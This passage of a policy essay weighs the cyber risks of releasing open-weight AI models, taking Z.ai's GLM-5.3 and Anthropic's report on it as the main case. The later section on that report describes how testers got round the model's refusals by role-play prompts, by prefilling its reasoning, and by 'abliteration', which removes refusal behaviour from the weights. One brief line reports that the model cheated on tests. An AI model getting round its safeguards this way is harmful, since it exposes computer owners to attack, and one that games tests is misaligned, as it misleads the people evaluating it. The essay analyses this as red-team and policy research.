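The removal didn't keep exploit code away from attackers for long, since other versions appeared within days. But the patch spread unusually fast. Microsoft said later in March that about 92 percent of Exchange servers had the patch or a temporary protection. The patch didn't remove the back doors that attackers had already left in servers they had broken into. In April the FBI got a court's permission to delete such back doors from hundreds of American machines.

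GitHub rewrote its policy that June after asking for comments. The policy now expressly allows exploit code and other material that can be used for both research and attacks. It forbids using the site itself to deliver an attack, and it lets GitHub restrict a particular exploit during a widespread attack, subject to appeal. This is a sensible compromise, because GitHub cannot remove copies kept elsewhere but can make an exploit somewhat harder to get during the few weeks when that matters most.

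### A model has no single flaw to patch

EternalBlue relies on one flaw, so one patch defeats it on any machine where the patch is installed. If people have a model that can find flaws and write exploits, they can use it to look for another flaw after the first is patched. A patch therefore reduces what people can do with one exploit much more than it reduces what they can do with the model.

Models also weaken an argument for publishing flaws without exploit code. In 2024 Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 descriptions of 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 percent of them, and Zero Day Clock puts the cost at $8.80 each. The sample was small, and GPT-4 exploited only 7 percent without the descriptions. But newer models are far better at this work, and they make a written description nearly as ready to use as a program. Companies then have less time to patch,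 even if no researcher publishes code.

A company can still protect its systems in general ways, such as separating its network into parts so that one break-in doesn't expose everything, requiring more than a password to log in, and rewriting old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error. These measures work against flaws nobody has found yet, so they limit what an attacker can do with a released model as well as with a single exploit. They are also slower and more expensive than installing a patch, which puts them closer to changing the locks in Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison.

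Companies can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a company has to deal with all of them, but the company can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every customer. Whether this favours the attacker or the company probably depends on whether customers can install the patch. Models can speed up finding flaws and writing patches, but they do less for a hospital that can't turn off a machine to update it.

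Patching doesn't help when the target isn't software. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice or protect the victims of fake sexual images. The success of computer security is a fair argument for open weights when the concern is hacking, but it barely applies to these harms or to biology.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai, a developer of open models, borrowed directly from coordinated disclosure when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It held back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model first. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended its training. On ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks that CAISI had given GLM-5.2, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5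 scored 78.0 percent.

Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason to delay open weights. The idea was older outside China. In 2019, OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", which is another name for the same custom. One of the students who replicated GPT-2 objected at the time that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several; Z.ai's delay was shorter than both the usual month and OpenAI's wait.

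The delay lasted between 11 and 14 days, depending on which source is right about when it ended. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report of August 29, says that Z.ai announced the weights the evening before. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology firm noze, dates their release to August 25, three days ahead of schedule. The firm took its information from Hugging Face, where a page can exist before its owner makes it public, which may explain the difference.

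It also didn't cover the whole family of models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article published while the full weights were still pending, reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version less than half the size. The article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so the early release may have mattered little. But by September 2 people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times, compared with about 94,000 for the full model, according to noze.

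A delay of this kind can do some good. Testers may find a failure that the developer can fix with more training, or one so serious that the developer decides to keep the weights private. They have to find it before release, because a later correction won't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can also let maintainers of important software search it for flaws with the new model. Axios reports that Z.ai opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

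Two weeks is very little time to repair the flaws such a search finds. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days just to produce a patch. In the invented example above, about three-quarters of machines would still be vulnerable two weeks after a patch came out, and many of the flaws the search finds would have no patch when the delay began.

Restrictions on closed models gave computer owners more time to prepare. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report that also criticises GLM-5.3's safeguards. That head start lasted more than four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. AISI also describes the gap between closed and open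 models as preparation time for people who protect computers, and measured it at four to seven months. How much those months helped depends on whether GLM-5.3 finds the same flaws as Mythos, which nobody has reported.

The delay also couldn't give Z.ai control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, and the company admitted it would have no such control. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and watch the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals are in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them.

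Its licence does little to help. Only companies with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. This might give Z.ai some say over how a very large cloud company runs the model, but it doesn't apply to a criminal group with eight rented processors. Other people had already published several compressed versions of the model by September 2.

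The biggest difference from coordinated disclosure is what ends the wait. A software researcher waits for a patch, and the 90-day limit exists mainly to stop a company from stalling. Z.ai waited until a date it had set in advance, when there was still no patch for the model and no public count of how many of the flaws it had found were fixed. A developer could follow the custom more closely by reporting the flaws its model finds and publishing the weights once most of the affected software had been patched or a longer deadline had passed. Machines that never get updated would still be vulnerable, and the next user of the model would still find new flaws.

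## Whether released weights lose or gain force with time

In the summer of 2026, three Chinese models in a row became the best open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 led in June. CAISI then scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the Chrome browser; GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent. In August GLM-5.3 overtook both. Copies of all three will survive, and people will be able to get and run them. But if attackers always move on to something better, the older releases may soon have no effect, and a lasting effect is the kind of permanence that matters most to a victim.

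### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by matching an open model to a closed one that performs similarly and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI estimates that open models in general have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

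| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI's narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less than 7 |
| CAISI's combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |

AISI warned that these figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Franco reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI* that Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months. On one test of writing exploits, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in less than five months.

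Defenders can use the lag between the best closed models and open ones to estimate roughly when an ability will reach everyone, but not how much harm will follow. An open model could match the best closed one and still be unable to hurt anybody, or it could trail by a year and be able to break into most hospitals' networks. The same lag can also mean very different gaps in ability. If the best models double the length of attack they can complete every four months, an open model four months behind can complete attacks half as long. If the doubling takes eight months, it can complete attacks about 71 percent as long.

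The lag can also change for reasons unrelated to defence. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation (training one model on another's answers) can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. If American companies learn to prevent this, the lag may grow. Hospitals would then have longer to prepare, though this would make them safer only if they used the time.

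### Overtaken models keep their abilities

A model's *absolute capability* is what it can do, and its *relative capability* is how it compares with the other models available at the time. Stored weights don't change, so a model that can write a working attack on a particular program in 2026 can write the same attack in 2036, even if every other model is better by then.

Suppose criminals use an open model to carry out 100 successful attacks a year. A better open model comes out, they all switch to it, and the number rises to 300. If every copy of the old model vanished, there would still be 300 attacks, so the old release has become harmless by the standard of marginal risk, even though nobody is any safer.

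In this example, the old release became harmless only because another developer published a better model. Without the better model, the old one would still account for 100 attacks a year. So a developer who defends a release by saying it will soon be obsolete is counting on someone else to release something more dangerous.

The total harm falls only if attackers give up or their targets become harder to attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, testers gave GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fixes for those flaws stop this particular attack, but anyone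 with the weights can give the model another pair of flaws. The model will stop being useful for such attacks only if browsers become harder to attack in general, or if people install fixes before the model can finish building an attack.

### What further training added to GLM-5.2

Fine-tuning alone can apparently improve an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing its architecture. Xu, in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, also reports that the two share a base model. Astral Codex Ten therefore seems to go too far in finding it reassuring that people with an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it", and so can't become leading AI laboratories themselves.

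Both accounts appear to rest on Z.ai's own description. NVIDIA's catalogue lists 744 billion weights for GLM-5.2, while the DeepLearning.AI article gives 753 billion for GLM-5.3. This difference of about 1 percent probably comes from counting different parts of the model. Both sets of weights are public, so a specialist could compare them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
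| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 53 | 60 | Artificial Analysis |
| Rank on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming projects | 5th | 2nd | Independent testers |
| Programs fully taken over, out of 100 tasks | 0 | 4 | Anthropic |

The largest gain comes from Z.ai's own tests, but Z.ai scored the older model, GLM-5.2, higher than CAISI had, so it did not exaggerate the gain by understating the older model's performance. On the Artificial Analysis index, the cost per task also rose from $0.44 to $0.68, so some of the gain may come from the model doing more work on each task. The programming result depends partly on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the testers used to run GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA.

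Z.ai trained the model in simulated workspaces, where it earned rewards for completing assigned tasks. The company's staff could not build enough of these workspaces, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was possible and graded the results. Its grades counted only if it also accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but according to the DeepLearning.AI article, it had not intended to more than double the score for exploiting them.

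Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2. Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 in June would have seen it score 20 to 25 percent on ExploitBench, and might have judged the release acceptable on that basis. But the same weights were most of what someone needed to build a model that scored over 50 percent. An assessor who wants to know what a permanent release might eventually do therefore has to try improving the model as well as testing it as released.

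GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone modify the model, but few people could do the kind of training Z.ai did, because it takes many processors and engineers with the right expertise. A government or a large company might manage it, but a criminal gang probably couldn't. Criminals can more easily improve the software around a model. Saxe expects attackers to manage teams of hacking agents that break into a network and spread through it while their operators are away. People could write such software for GLM-5.2 years after its release without changing its weights.

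Running a model also gets cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as closed models with similar abilities as agents. The same weights should get even cheaper to run as hardware improves. Renting a machine for Kimi K3 cost about $39,000 a month in November 2026. If that price halved every two years, it would be under $10,000 by late 2030. Some attackers who can't afford the model today could afford it then, though they might prefer a smaller and better one.

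Papers can gain force in a similar way. The smallpox genome became more useful to a would-be attacker once biologists learned to build large viruses from synthetic DNA. But later papers usually build on earlier ones, whereas a new model often replaces an old one completely. Every leading language model still uses ideas from Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, while hardly anyone would choose GPT-2, released two years later, for serious work. An important paper can therefore keep its effect longer than a set of weights. GLM-5.2 is partly an exception, because Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from its weights.

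### Open models in defence

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders also gain from this. Their best example is Hugging Face, which switched to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after security filters on closed models blocked its investigation of the break-in.

The hosting company's filters can't easily tell a defender from someone who wants to copy an attack. To investigate a break-in, a defender has to show a model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, and a copycat would ask the same question. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to use GLM-5.2. People who run an open model on their own machines can also keep the records of an attack private, which AISI lists among the benefits of open weights.

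The computer scientist Andrew Ng and his team had the same trouble as Hugging Face. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws.

Companies with closed models have tried to solve this by giving approved organisations more access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. By July 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had grown from about 50 partners to roughly 200, in about 15 countries. That still leaves out nearly every organisation with computers to protect. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools. A company under attack may not have time to apply for access, so it helps to already have a model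 on its own disk that no one else can switch off.

The Hugging Face case shows that filters can fail a defender in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly defenders can turn what a model finds into repairs. The Italian technology firm noze cites the paper on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code, in which manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. A volunteer who maintains a free program might have to sort through hundreds of such reports, while attackers, who also have to sort them, can stop at the first flaw that works.

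Amodei disagrees with the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders. He thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, and his main example is pandemic viruses. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, to show that defence takes years even in the best case.

An Astral Codex Ten essay argues for less worry, because most bioterrorists have been incompetent. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median death toll is zero, and the essay argues that traditional agents such as anthrax don't scale to mass killing. But those attackers had no capable model to help them, and Amodei is thinking of viruses that could cause a pandemic. Laboratory trials have not yet shown, though, that models give novices the ability his argument depends on.

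If a released model did have that ability, time alone would do little to reduce the danger, since nobody can patch human immune systems the way companies patch software. The model would stay dangerous at least until governments had better defences, such as stockpiled vaccines and reliable screening of DNA orders.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its report on GLM-5.3 on September 29, 2026, about a month after Z.ai released the weights. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model "significantly" increases the hacking abilities available to malicious people, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

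On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Anthropic's own test, which required a model to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of the tasks and Mythos in 6 percent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In a separate session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page.

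These results undercut the DeepLearning.AI article's suggestion, made before the full weights of GLM-5.3 came out, that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. The article cited joint US and UK tests in July, in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. Those results were reassuring about Kimi K3, but an open model that could write complete attacks appeared the following month.

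Anthropic's testers also tried to get round GLM-5.3's refusals, and succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Telling the model to play a hostile autonomous agent worked 64 percent of the time. Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, so that it continued as if it had already agreed to help, worked 92 percent of the time. The testers also "abliterated" the model, which means they found the part of its internal processing that produces refusals and removed it from the weights. The altered version refused only 6 percent of harmful requests and still did most ordinary tasks normally.

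Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This fairly compares what the public can do with each model, but part of the difference comes from hosting. Only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so nobody else can abliterate it. Training GLM-5.3 to refuse more reliably might not have helped much, since a recent preprint found no current method of protecting open models that withstands every kind of tampering, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

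Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a further financial reason to publicise the dangers of a free competitor. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on September 17, and in late October another tester, Irregular, reported that it had carried out multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in separate tests. Cheating may inflate a model's scores, which is a reason for some caution about all of GLM-5.3's results.

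### Replies to the report

Tom's Hardware found Anthropic's success in removing the safeguards unsurprising, because people already share many abliterated models on Hugging Face. It also pointed out that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. Both points are true, but anyone who can pay can rent the processors, and the attack on Chrome that cost $20.40 used the smaller Flash model.

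Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied on October 6. According to the summary in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), he argued that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Anthropic says it doesn't want such a ban. Lambert's observation is still evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence against slower harm, because investigators may never learn which model wrote an attacker's commands, especially if the attacker ran it privately.

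Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued in July that openness makes AI safer because more people look for problems, and that a world relying on one closed model would have a "single point of attack". He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos more widely: "Just because Mythos is not available, open models are available anyhow." This was an exaggeration at the time, since GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic's September results showed that it had become much closer to the truth, at least for writing exploits.

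In a later statement to a select committee, Huang called open models important to America's AI leadership and said that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. The article contrasts his views with Anthropic's warnings, but he doesn't respond to the report's findings in any passage it quotes. Evaluation before release could catch a dangerous model, but users can easily remove safeguards afterwards, as GLM-5.3 shows.

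Huang had left Nvidia by mid-November. People in the industry told the *Financial Times* that open models would progress more slowly without his money and support, as quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If they are right, defenders will have longer to prepare for each new ability. But GLM-5.3 and its contemporaries will remain among the best open models for longer, so their marginal effect will fade more slowly.

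### When a permanent release becomes harmless

Most open models are harmless from the start, because they can't do anything dangerous and nobody could afford to train them to. If a model can help with an attack, the harm fades if defenders remove the weaknesses it exploits and keep them from coming back. They have to do this on nearly all the machines an attacker might choose, and faster than people improve the model or the software around it. The earlier example in which the harm halves every year assumes that defenders keep this up.

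If released weights stop adding to the danger only because every attacker has a better model, the people under attack are no safer unless the newer models help defenders more than attackers.

The harm from released weights lasts if the targets can't change. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap hacking tools will do the most damage to equipment such as old security cameras, door-entry panels, and heating and cooling systems. Owners often don't know exactly what they have connected to their networks, and they seldom update it. An open model that can break into one of these cameras today may still be able to do so in ten years, unless somebody replaces the camera. Similarly, people who appear in fake sexual images can't change their faces, and a model that makes such images well enough to humiliate someone can still do so after better models appear.

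Even if a model becomes obsolete within a year of its release, that may be too late if someone could use it in the first month to kill a great many people. Defenders would need to be ready for such an attack before the weights came out, and they may have only the months by which open models trail closed ones to prepare.
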